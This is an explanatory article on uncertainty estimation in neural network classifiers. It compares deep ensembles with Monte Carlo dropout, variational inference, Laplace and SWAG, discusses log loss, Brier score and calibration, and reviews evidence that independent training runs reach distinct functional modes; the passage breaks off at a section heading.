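# Deep Ensembles and Single-Mode Posterior Approximations: Neural Network Uncertainty at a Fixed Test-Time Budget

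## How averaging over networks estimates uncertainty, and how it is scored

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible class. These probabilities matter when people act on them, for instance by passing doubtful cases to a human, but the probability a network gives its answer is often too high. It may assign 99% to answers that are right far less often than that. One family of remedies averages the probabilities from several versions of the network with different weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

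The versions of the network can come from separate training runs, each starting from fresh random weights, in which case they form a deep ensemble. They can also come from a single run, if a method fits a probability distribution around the trained weights and samples from it. Bayesian statistics motivates this sampling, which needs much less training, but deep ensembles have performed better in most comparisons. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still calls them the gold standard, though it adds that their lead narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

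### One confident network, and others that fit as well

A classifier's last step is the softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores (logits) into probabilities that sum to one. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates how these probabilities can be overconfident far from the training data. The data constrain the scores between training points, but beyond those points the fitted curve extrapolates and the scores grow. The softmax then converts a large score into a probability of nearly 1, which does not reflect how little data supports the prediction.

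A tiny classifier shows the problem and the remedy. Let it have two input features and give class A the probability σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and suppose x₂ is zero in every training example. Training settles w₁, say at 2. The gradient for w₂ is always zero, so gradient descent leaves w₂ wherever the random initialisation put it: perhaps at 3 in one run and at −3 in another. The two networks have the same training loss, and at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 both give class A a probability of 0.88. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 one gives 0.99 and the other 0.27. The average, 0.63, is a better description of what the training data support than either number alone. (Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would pull w₂ to zero, and the single network would then answer 0.88 as though x₂ could not matter.)

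Deep networks have the same ambiguity, since with finite data many weight settings can explain the observations equally well (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019, *Deep Ensembles*). In the toy case, though, a straight line of equally good settings joins w₂ = 3 to w₂ = −3, so a distribution fitted around one solution could reach the other. The loss surface of a deep network (the training loss as a function of all its weights) has many separate low-loss solutions, or modes. Each lies in a basin, a region where averaging weights along a straight line does not raise the loss much. The straight line between two independently trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss.

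### The posterior and its approximations

Bayesian statistics has a rule for how much each weight setting should count. One starts with a prior p(w), a distribution over weights before any data, and updates it to the posterior:

p(w | data) = p(data | w) p(w) / p(data)

A prediction for a new input x is then the average over the posterior, called the Bayesian model average:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw ≈ (1/K) Σₖ p(y | x, wₖ)

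The right side approximates the integral using K weight settings drawn from the posterior. Each setting requires running the network once on x (one forward pass), so each prediction takes K passes.

The trouble is p(data), which is itself an integral over every possible weight setting and is out of reach for a network with millions of weights. Finding a single peak of the posterior is easy by comparison. Ordinary training with weight decay does that already, since it minimises −log p(data | w) − log p(w) for a Gaussian prior. Everything else needs an approximation, and Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, write all the usual ones in the same form: replace the posterior by some distribution q(w) that is easy to sample, then average over K draws. A deep ensemble is a set of K point masses, one on each trained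 network:

q(w) = (1/K) Σₖ δ(w − wₖ)

A single-mode method places one distribution, typically a Gaussian N(ŵ, Σ), around one trained solution ŵ and can draw any number of samples from it. An ensemble has only K members, but they are at K different points in weight space.

There is some dispute about whether a deep ensemble counts as Bayesian. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, describe it as a discrete approximation to the Bayesian model average, but note that adding members never makes it converge to the posterior, because every member sits at a local peak. The ensemble also gives each trained network equal weight, regardless of how much posterior probability lies around it.

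**Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at test time, running K passes with fresh random masks, and averaging the outputs. In each pass, layer i uses the weights Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ), where Mᵢ is the trained weight matrix and each entry of the mask zᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise. This works for any network trained with dropout, without retraining. Gal and Ghahramani call the resulting distribution highly multimodal in weight space, because each mask pattern is its own cluster of weights. Later literature still groups dropout with the single-mode methods because every pattern uses the same trained matrices with some columns set to zero.

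**Mean-field variational inference** gives each weight its own Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that training adjusts together. "Mean-field" means that the weights vary independently. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) introduced the standard algorithm, Bayes by Backprop. It samples each weight as w = μ + σz, where z comes from a standard normal distribution. The method doubles the number of parameters and is hard to train. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), Valdenegro-Toro reports that training takes several times more epochs (passes through the training data) and that the loss explodes on large models.

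**The Laplace approximation.** Near a peak ŵ of the posterior the gradient is zero, so to second order log p(w | data) ≈ constant − ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ), where H is the curvature of the training loss (summed over the data, and including the prior's penalty) at ŵ. Exponentiating a quadratic gives a Gaussian:

q(w) = N(ŵ, H⁻¹)

The variance is smaller in directions where the loss rises more steeply. The method can be applied after training, even to a network somebody else trained. For a million weights, H has 10¹² entries, so practical versions keep only the diagonal or a compact block structure, or treat only the last layer.

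**SWAG.** Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, read the Gaussian off the path of gradient descent. Starting from a trained network, they continue with a high constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around the basin, and they record the running mean w̄ (known by itself as SWA, stochastic weight averaging), the variance of each weight, and the last r deviations from the running mean, stacked as the columns of a matrix D. With S the diagonal matrix of variances,

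q(w) = N(w̄, ½(S + DDᵀ/(r − 1)))

and a sample is w = w̄ + (1/√2) S^½ z₁ + D z₂/√(2(r − 1)), for standard normal vectors z₁ and z₂. The D term lets weights vary together, which a mean-field Gaussian cannot do. For networks with batch normalisation, layers that rescale activations using stored averages, they recompute those averages after each draw. Maddox and colleagues found that the theory that inspired SWAG rests on assumptions that deep networks violate. The fitted Gaussian nonetheless followed the posterior closely along the directions they checked, within the one basin.

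### Why a fitted distribution settles on one mode

Laplace and SWAG stay near one solution by construction. Variational inference could in principle spread out, and the reason it does not lies in what it minimises, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior p:

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(w) log [q(w)/p(w | data)] dw

Training does not require knowing p(data). Substituting Bayes' rule gives KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖prior) − E[log p(data | w)] + log p(data), with the expectation over q. The last term does not depend on q, so training can minimise the sum of the first two, which keeps q near the prior while fitting the data with weights sampled from q.

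The divergence weights errors by q. The logarithm is huge where q puts probability and the posterior has almost none, but the integrand is zero where the posterior has probability and q has none. If the posterior consists of two equal, well-separated modes, a q that matches one perfectly and ignores the other has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. If q instead stretches to cover both modes, some of its probability, say 1%, falls in the region between them. With 50,000 training images, a rise of only 0.1 in the mean loss lowers the log posterior by 5,000, so that 1% adds about 50 to the divergence. Missing half of the posterior therefore raises the divergence far less than putting a little probability between the modes. Even with a hundred equal modes, a q that kept just one would have a divergence of only log 100, or about 4.6.

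This happens because a single Gaussian cannot cover two modes without also covering what lies between them, not because the optimiser is defective. A q made of several Gaussians would avoid the problem but need more computation.

### Why averaging helps, and when it helps a lot

Let pₖ be the probability that sample k gives to the correct class, and p̄ the average of the pₖ. The usual penalty for a prediction is the log loss, −log p. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

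log p̄ ≥ (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

so the loss of the averaged prediction, −log p̄, is never higher than the average loss of the members. The difference between them is exactly (1/K) Σₖ log(p̄/pₖ). It is zero only if all the members give the correct class the same probability, and for small disagreements it is close to the variance of the pₖ divided by 2p̄².

If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class, their log losses are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. Their mixture assigns it 0.6, for a loss of 0.511. If the networks instead assign 0.65 and 0.55, the mixture's probability and loss are the same, but the members' average loss is only 0.514, so averaging gains almost nothing. The members' probabilities are six times further apart in the first pair, and the gain from averaging is about forty times larger.

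The inequality compares the mixture with the average member, not the best one, and on that input the network at 0.9 would have done better alone. It also holds for any source of samples, including dropout and SWAG, so it cannot by itself explain why ensembles should win. By the identity, the mixture's loss is the average loss of its members minus a bonus for disagreement. A single-mode method can always increase disagreement by widening its Gaussian, but samples further from the trained solution tend to be worse networks, which raises the average loss. Independent training runs produce networks that are all as good as a normally trained one, so if they also disagree, the ensemble gets the bonus without its members being less accurate.

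For the Brier score, a squared-error measure, the relation is even simpler. On every input, the ensemble's improvement over its average member equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes. McAfee and Barnes use this fact in a study of ensembles of 100 networks trained to predict El Niño in climate simulations. When they moved to simulated future decades, where the inputs no longer resembled the training period, the networks disagreed more, so the ensemble's advantage grew. This illustrates why averaging should matter most on unfamiliar data, although the baseline is a single network rather than another way of drawing samples.

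### Scores

The *test log-likelihood* is the average of log p(correct class) over the test set. Its negative is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), for which lower is better. Confident errors raise the NLL sharply. A test example whose correct class has a predicted probability of 0.001 contributes 6.9 to the sum being averaged, so a few such examples can dominate the result.

The *Brier score* compares the whole vector of predicted probabilities with the truth. For each input it is (1/C) Σ (p(c | x) − t(c))², summed over the C classes, where t(c) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. (Some authors, including McAfee and Barnes, leave out the 1/C.) The penalty has an upper limit, so a very bad prediction affects the Brier score less than it affects the NLL. Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

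*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, asks only whether confidence matches accuracy, where confidence is the probability of the predicted class. One sorts the test predictions into bins B by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (|B|/n) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

where |B| is the number of the n predictions in the bin. If the answers given with 90% confidence are right 80% of the time, that bin contributes 0.1 times its share of the data. ECE is easy to read and easy to fool. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives 10% to everything is perfectly calibrated and useless. The result also depends on how one draws the bins.

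*Temperature scaling* is a correction that affects all of these scores. It divides the logits by a number T, tuned on held-out data, before the softmax. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the top probability is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2. Accuracy stays the same because the ranking of the classes does not change. Since this simple correction removes much of a single network's overconfidence, Ashukha and colleagues argue that log-likelihoods are comparable only when each method uses its best temperature.

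### Three budgets

Whether one method beats another on the same budget depends on which resource the budget limits. The methods compare roughly as follows, where m is the number of weights in one network and K is the number of samples.

| Method | Forward passes per prediction | Stored numbers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | K | K·m | K full runs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | K | m | one run |
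| Mean-field variational inference | K | 2m | one longer run |
| Laplace approximation | K | m plus the curvature estimate | one run, then a curvature computation |
| SWAG | K | (r + 2)·m | one run plus extra epochs |

Ten dropout samples and ten ensemble members take about the same computation at test time. The ensemble needs ten times the memory and ten times the training, though its members can be trained independently in parallel. Methods that randomise only the last layer are an exception to the first column, because they compute the rest of the network once and repeat only a small final step.

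Distillation trains a single new network to reproduce the output probabilities of the whole ensemble. Prediction then requires only one forward pass and one set of weights. However, distillation adds a training run to those already needed for the ensemble, and the new network only approximates the ensemble.

### The puzzle in 2019

The modern case for deep ensembles began with *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Its simple method is to train several networks on the full dataset from different random initialisations, shuffle the data differently for each, and average their predicted probabilities. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, the classical way to make ensemble members differ, made results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

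On the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers), the ensemble beat Monte Carlo dropout on error, NLL and Brier score with the same number of passes. When networks trained on digits were shown letters, dropout still gave some confident answers, while the ensemble's probabilities spread out much faster as it grew. On ImageNet, a thousand-class photograph dataset, the NLL fell from 0.959 for one network to 0.809 for five and 0.789 for ten, so five members gave almost nine tenths of the gain from ten. The ImageNet experiment included no Bayesian competitor, so it shows only that ensembling helps at scale.

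Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a broader test in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, studying dataset shift, when test inputs differ from the training data. They applied 16 kinds of corruption to images, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. The ensembles had a much smaller test-time budget, with 10 networks, while the sampling methods averaged predictions from 128 forward passes.

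The ensembles still scored best. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the median NLL over the corrupted test sets was 0.653 for the ensemble, 0.771 for dropout, 0.823 for variational inference, 0.871 for a temperature-scaled single network and 1.120 for a plain one. On ImageNet, the ensemble's median was 2.446 and the single network's was 2.912, while dropout did worse than both at 3.046. Methods that randomised only the last layer did about as well as the single network or worse.

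The gap was widest under the most severe shift. On CIFAR-10 the median calibration errors of the ensemble and of dropout were nearly equal, at 0.037 and 0.034, but at the upper quartile, among the harder corruptions, they were 0.110 and 0.174. Temperature scaling did well on clean images but worse on shifted ones, which makes sense because it applies the same T to every input. On Criteo, a dataset of advertising clicks, it gave the shifted predictions a worse Brier score than no correction did.

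There were exceptions. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, variational inference did best by a wide margin, despite having the lowest accuracy on the clean test set. At the most severe shifts on Criteo, dropout overtook the ensemble in Brier score. The variational results are also weaker evidence than they look, because Ovadia and colleagues had to remove batch normalisation, change the activation function and make only some of the layers random to get the method to train on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they report it for the last layer alone. Some of its deficit may therefore come from the altered network rather than the posterior approximation. Dropout ran on a nearly standard network, so the comparison with dropout is cleaner.

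The greater capacity of ten networks may also explain the ensemble's advantage. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single and dropout networks on CIFAR-10 and saw no improvement under medium or strong shift. This counts against the simplest version of that explanation, though doubling the width is not the same computation as running ten networks.

Deep ensembles, the method with the least theory behind it, gave the best probabilities from fewer samples. Fort and colleagues suggested that the Bayesian approximations did worse because they describe only one mode well, while independent runs land in several modes whose predictions differ. Their measurements of that difference supported the idea. If they are right, a posterior approximation that covers many modes should do as well as an ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had raised another possibility. Bayesian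 averaging assumes that some setting of the weights is the true model and gradually concentrates on it as data accumulate, whereas an ensemble combines models that may all be wrong. If no setting is the true model, even the exact posterior would not guarantee good probabilities on shifted data, and a better approximation to it might not help.

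## Comparing predictions within one training run and across runs

Fort and colleagues tested their one-mode explanation by measuring how much the predictions of different networks differ. If the explanation is right, averaging predictions over training runs should help more than averaging them around one solution, even if the local distribution fits well.

Testing this requires a rule for when two solutions count as different. Distance between weights is a poor rule because swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's position in weight space but not the function it computes. A layer of 64 units has 64! (about 10⁸⁹) such orderings. Fort and colleagues therefore use "mode" to mean a distinct function, and they compare networks by their predictions on images not used in training.

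They trained three networks on CIFAR-10: a small convolutional network that reached 64% test accuracy, a medium one that reached 71%, and ResNet20, a 20-layer network with shortcut connections between layers, which reached 90%. For harder problems, they trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and the larger ResNet50 on ImageNet. The first two networks are weak classifiers even by the standards of 2019, so the ResNet results matter more.

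### Agreement within a run and between runs

For each pair of networks they computed two numbers. The cosine similarity of the weights is

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

which is 1 if the weight vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The disagreement is the share of the N test images to which the two networks give different labels:

d = (1/N) Σₙ 1[f(xₙ; w₁) ≠ f(xₙ; w₂)]

Checkpoints from a single run, which are copies of the weights saved during training, were largely similar in both weights and predictions. The final networks of separate runs had nearly perpendicular weights and disagreed much more often. The perpendicular weights are weak evidence by themselves that the runs learned different functions, because two random vectors with a million entries are almost always close to perpendicular, and reordering a network's hidden units could also make its weights nearly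 perpendicular to the originals without changing its function. The main evidence is the disagreement between their predictions. The rate of disagreement was about the same for every pair of runs, so there was no sign that the runs fell into a few recurring solutions.

Fort and colleagues also plotted the predictions in two dimensions with t-SNE, an algorithm designed to keep similar items close together. The predictions from three runs formed three separate paths. Since t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, the plot is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

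### Sampling around one solution

Checkpoints are only a rough stand-in for samples from a Bayesian method. Fort and colleagues therefore took a trained solution w₀ and sampled around it in four ways:

- *Random directions.* They picked a random direction v and evaluated the network at w₀ + tv for various step sizes t. This assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior.
- *Dropout.* They applied dropout to the trained weights many times, varying the share of units kept.
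- *Diagonal Gaussian.* They computed the mean and standard deviation of each weight over the last steps of training and drew every weight independently. This is close to SWAG without its low-rank term.
- *Low-rank Gaussian.* They found the k directions in which the recent weights had varied most, v₁ to vₖ, and drew w = μ + Σ zᵢvᵢ, with each zᵢ from a standard normal distribution.

In the t-SNE plots, samples from all four methods stayed near the run they came from, and none overlapped with another run. Some were far from w₀ in weight space but still made much the same predictions as w₀.

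Fort and colleagues found further support for this when they computed predictions at many points on the plane through the origin of weight space and two independently trained solutions. Accuracy was similar around the two solutions, but networks near each solution agreed mostly with that solution. These networks included samples from a Gaussian fitted along the first solution's training path.

### Disagreement at a given accuracy

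Disagreement between samples improves their average prediction only if the samples stay accurate, so Fort and colleagues plotted disagreement against accuracy in what they call the diversity–accuracy plane. Each point is one network. One axis shows its accuracy a, and the other shows its disagreement d with a reference solution, divided by its error rate 1 − a. They divided by the error rate because a less accurate network has more room to disagree.

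They compared the points with two idealised curves. Let the reference have accuracy a*, and let there be C classes. Suppose first that the two networks make their errors independently. They can disagree because only the reference is right, because only the sample is right, or because both are wrong in different ways. In the last case, if the wrong labels are random, the two wrong answers differ with probability (C − 2)/(C − 1). Adding these up gives

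d = a*(1 − a) + (1 − a*)a + (1 − a*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

Now suppose instead that the sample is a perturbed copy of the reference, which changes each label with probability p to a random other label. A correct label survives with probability 1 − p, and an incorrect one becomes correct with probability p/(C − 1), so

a = a*(1 − p) + (1 − a*)p/(C − 1)

The disagreement is p itself, and solving for it gives

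d = (C − 1)(a* − a)/(Ca* − 1)

Suppose there are 10 classes, and the reference has accuracy 0.90 and the sample 0.85. If their errors are independent, they disagree on a fraction of about 0.233 of inputs (0.135 + 0.085 + 0.013). If the sample is a perturbed copy of the reference, the fraction is about 0.056 (9 × 0.05/8). The independent network therefore disagrees with the reference about four times as often as a perturbed copy with the same accuracy.

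The difference matters most when the sample is as accurate as the reference. At a = a* = 0.90, the independent network still disagrees with the reference on 18.9% of images, while the perturbed copy disagrees on none, because its predictions can differ from the reference's only if its accuracy falls.

Fort and colleagues call these curves the upper and lower limits, though neither is a strict bound. Two networks with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.85 would disagree on 25% of images if they never erred on the same image. They would disagree on only 5% if the less accurate network's predictions differed from the other's only on images the other classified correctly.

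Independent runs combined accuracy and disagreement better than samples from any of the four local methods. This held for all three networks on CIFAR-10, for CIFAR-100 and for ImageNet. The gap was larger for harder problems and more powerful networks, which is reassuring because the small networks were weak. Even the independent runs fell short of the curve for independent errors, probably because an image that is hard for one network tends to be hard for the others.

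The local samples followed a separate curve, which Fort and colleagues modeled by letting correct labels change with probability p₊ and incorrect ones with probability p₋ = p₊ᵉ, where e is a fitted exponent. (The paper swaps the names of the resulting formulas for accuracy and disagreement.) The best fit for ResNet20 on CIFAR-100 was e = 0.22, which means that a perturbation that changes 5% of the correct labels changes about 52% of the incorrect ones. The local samples therefore differ from the reference mostly on images it already had wrong.

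### Unfamiliar and corrupted images

The plane compares each sample with one reference. An average also depends on how much the samples differ from one another, and on their full probabilities as well as their top labels. Fort and colleagues therefore drew five samples with each method and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which they define as

Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

where pₘ is the prediction of sample m and p̄ is the average prediction. Divided by the number of samples, this is exactly how much the entropy of the average (its spread over the classes) exceeds the average entropy of the members. It therefore measures how much averaging softens a prediction.

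Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were shown SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes fits a house number, so a good method should spread its probability across all ten.

| Source of the samples | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions | 0.155 |
| Within one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian (rank 5) | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

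Averaging over the diagonal Gaussian hardly changes the prediction, so if the trained network is overconfident on an image of a house number, the average will be too. Predictions from independent runs differ more than eleven times as much by this measure.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, independent runs again had the highest divergence, by a wider margin than on clean images. This fits the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, in which the ensemble's advantage was largest under severe corruption. However, the link between disagreement and the ensemble's advantage is a correlation, because neither experiment varied disagreement while holding the rest of the method fixed.

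Fort and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of averaging add up or replace each other by comparing a single network, local sampling around one network, an ensemble, and an ensemble with local sampling around every member. They used ten samples for each local method and, on CIFAR-10, discarded any with validation accuracy below 0.65. Local sampling outperformed the single network, ensembling did better still, and the combination did best. The ranking was the same on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. This supports the idea that local sampling provides a real benefit within each mode, such as a better estimate of its centre, and that ensembling adds a different benefit.

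However, those curves account for training runs but not forward passes. Five members with ten local samples each need fifty passes per prediction, while a plain ensemble of five needs five, so some of the gain from combining the methods may come from the extra computation. Averaging each member's weights over the last few epochs avoids the extra passes, since each member still needs only one. Fort and colleagues found that weight averaging and local sampling helped less when the individual networks had converged to better solutions.

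### Where the differences between runs come from

Two ordinary training runs differ in their initial weights and in the order of their training data. Fort and colleagues varied these separately and together. Each change alone made the predictions diverge, initialisation more than data order, and the two together had the largest effect. Data order had more effect at higher learning rates, where each batch of examples moves the weights further. Even runs with identical initial weights and batches gave slightly different predictions on graphics processors, whose arithmetic is not exactly repeatable, but such runs matched perfectly on Google's TPU chips.

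Later experiments do not support treating initialisation as more important than data order. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, built ensembles of language models with 300 million parameters, each trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of text. Changing only the initialisation or only the data order gave most of the benefit of ensembling, and data order helped slightly more. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that the two had about equal influence on accuracy outside the training distribution. In the most extreme case, either could shift that accuracy by more than 90 percentage points without affecting ordinary test accuracy.

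A likely reason is that early training amplifies almost any difference. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a ResNet-20, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach solutions separated by a high-loss barrier. When they made the same change 0.5% of the way through training, it had a much smaller effect.

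Kwok and colleagues then checked whether the two solutions were the same function with its hidden units reordered. They searched for the ordering that best aligned the two networks' weights, but it did not lower the barrier. A better search might find an ordering that does, but the networks' internal representations also differed more when the barrier was higher. So separate initialisations are a convenient way to get different functions, but apparently they aren't necessary if the runs diverge early enough.

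### Why curved paths between solutions do not refute the account

In 2018 two groups independently found that low-loss paths connect separately trained networks, which seems to contradict the picture of separate modes. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, fixed two trained networks w₁ and w₂ as the ends of a curve with one adjustable point θ:

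φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, for t from 0 to 1

They then trained θ to minimise the average loss along the curve. At each step they drew a random t, computed the loss of the network at φ(t), and took a gradient step on θ to reduce it. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the test error rose as high as 90%, the error rate of random guessing. The error stayed nearly constant along the trained curves.

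In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) used a technique from physical chemistry to find paths between solutions. They placed a chain of weight settings between two solutions and moved each setting downhill at right angles to the chain, adding more settings where the loss was still high. The loss along the resulting paths was essentially flat. They concluded that the solutions are perhaps best seen as points on one connected low-loss surface rather than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

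But solutions with equal loss can make different predictions. In the two-feature classifier described earlier, every value of w₂ gives the same training loss, but different values give different predictions when x₂ is not zero. Deep networks behave similarly along the curved paths. Fort and colleagues built such a path and found that accuracy stayed fairly constant along it while the predictions changed. Draxler and colleagues found at most 70% overlap between the sets of test images that two of their solutions misclassified.

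Garipov and colleagues trained two ResNet-164 networks independently on CIFAR-100 and joined them by a curve in weight space. They then averaged the predictions of the network at one end (t = 0) with those of a second network further along the curve. The pair's error began to fall when the second network was at about t = 0.1, and from t = 0.4 onwards it was as low as that of the two endpoints averaged together.

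These paths are therefore compatible with what Fort and colleagues found. A Gaussian around w₁ spreads in straight lines from its centre, and there is no reason to expect its samples to follow a particular curve through a space with millions of dimensions. But if predictions change gradually along a connected surface, the number of "modes" depends on how large a difference one chooses to count. The paths also suggest that a method able to move along the surface could find usefully different networks without training each from scratch. Garipov and colleagues used this idea to propose a way of building ensembles with less training.

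### What the local methods left out

Fort and colleagues sampled around fully trained solutions, after the training schedule had cut the learning rate several times. The weights move little at that stage, so a Gaussian fitted to their recent values will be narrow. For this reason, Maddox and colleagues designed SWAG to keep the learning rate high. The diagonal Gaussian's low divergence may therefore be due as much to its narrowness as to its confinement to one mode. Random directions use no information about the posterior, yet they gave more varied predictions than either Gaussian, which suggests that width matters.

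The comparison also used simple methods. It included no Laplace approximation and no network trained from the start by variational inference, so its evidence about those methods is indirect. The diversity–accuracy plane partly addresses this limitation by showing that as a Gaussian widens, its samples become less accurate as well as disagreeing more. However, it cannot show that a better-shaped local distribution would face the same trade-off.

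In an appendix, Fort and colleagues tested one more ambitious sampler, cyclical Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC draws a sequence of weight settings, each starting from the last, and the cyclical version periodically raises the learning rate so that the chain can leave one mode and settle in another. They ran it on ResNet-18 for three cycles of 50 epochs, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Networks from different cycles differed considerably, but significantly less than networks from independent runs did. Fort and colleagues suspect that this is because the cycles share an initialisation. The result is based on four experiments per dataset.

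A sampler can visit several modes and still sample the posterior incorrectly. *On Cyclical MCMC Sampling* (2024) shows that cyclical samplers do not in general converge to the right distribution. On a simple mixture of Gaussians with unequal variances, the sampler captured the shape of each mode well but gave the modes the wrong relative weights.

Other samplers have come closer to ensembles in diversity, or exceeded them. *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2024) compared methods for outlining structures in heart scans. Dropout gave less varied functions than a deep ensemble, as Fort and colleagues would predict. One version of a stochastic-gradient sampler gave slightly less varied functions than the ensemble, and the other gave more varied ones. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) describes a sampler whose predictions varied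 more than the standard version's and about as much as those of a reference method that needs far more compute. The low diversity that Fort and colleagues measured thus seems to be a property of local approximations that need little compute, not of Bayesian sampling in general.

### Later measurements

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, ran the nearest recent equivalent of the original comparison, and their results support it. They argue that the important property of an ensemble is how often its members make the same mistake. They obtained members from a single basin by training two copies of one initial network on separate halves of CIFAR-10, with settings chosen to keep the loss low on the straight line between them, and taking networks from along that line. They obtained members from different basins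 by training from different initialisations.

| | Same basin | Different initialisations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-22: both wrong, same answer | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| ResNet-22: both wrong, different answers | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| ResNet-22: ensemble accuracy | 72.2% | 78.2% |
| VGG-11: both wrong, same answer | 0.196 | 0.112 |
| VGG-11: both wrong, different answers | 0.043 | 0.076 |
| VGG-11: ensemble accuracy | 72.9% | 78.0% |
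| Perceptron: both wrong, same answer | 0.245 | 0.185 |
| Perceptron: both wrong, different answers | 0.165 | 0.206 |
| Perceptron: ensemble accuracy | 52.4% | 53.8% |

When two ResNets from the same basin were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 81% of the time, compared with 56% for ResNets from different initialisations. For the perceptron, a plain network without convolutions, the figures were 60% and 47%, and the two kinds of ensemble were also closer in accuracy. Hepburn and colleagues note that perceptrons in one basin can have nearly perpendicular weights, which may explain the smaller difference. The comparison is imperfect because the same-basin members are mixtures of two networks trained on different data and may be less accurate individually.

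Networks in a single basin can thus differ somewhat, so "one basin, one function" is too strong a summary. Kwok and colleagues likewise found that networks with no barrier between them still differed in their internal representations. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, examined sets of networks that shared the first part of their training and ended in one linearly connected region. Their weights spread out in as many independent directions as the number of networks allowed, even with more than 300 copies of the small network LeNet.

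Ensemble members can have some parameters of their own and still make nearly the same predictions. BatchEnsemble's members share one set of weights, with small adjustments for each member. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated the pairwise disagreement measurement with four members, using a three-layer perceptron trained on MNIST digits. The BatchEnsemble members hardly ever disagreed, even on shifted or unfamiliar images, while independently trained networks disagreed substantially.

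The evidence for larger models is more indirect. When Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of two separately trained language models, the result scored 35% on average over three question-answering benchmarks, close to random guessing. An ensemble of two models with 300 million parameters, which averages outputs instead, scored 60%. This shows that the models lie in different basins and that their outputs combine well, but Kim and colleagues did not measure local samples for comparison.

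Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that separately trained networks with similar test accuracy can differ greatly in how well they detect images from outside the training distribution. Five runs of the DenseNet-121 architecture on ImageNet all had accuracies between 74.2% and 74.5%. But with the RankFeat detection method, the share of out-of-distribution images that the detector accepted as in-distribution ranged from 46.6% to 84.7% across five runs of the same architecture. RankFeat is an extreme case; with the top softmax probability as the detector, the range on a set of nature photographs was only 55.7% to 61.0%.

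Fort and colleagues' account is still the usual explanation in 2026. Gillis and Trappenberg write that methods reaching several modes consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates, but they also rate some methods that need only one network and one pass among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Independent runs do not produce different predictions for every kind of network. Earlier work found that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, tend to converge to similar functions from different initialisations. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, trained ensembles of diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of faces. Averaging lowered the training objective slightly but did not reliably improve the images, and in one example the ensemble beat its average member but not its best. They consider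 the similarity of the functions only part of the explanation, since a lower training objective does not necessarily mean better-looking images. The case for ensembling a new kind of model therefore depends on measuring how much its independent runs disagree.

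## Comparing methods at an equal number of forward passes

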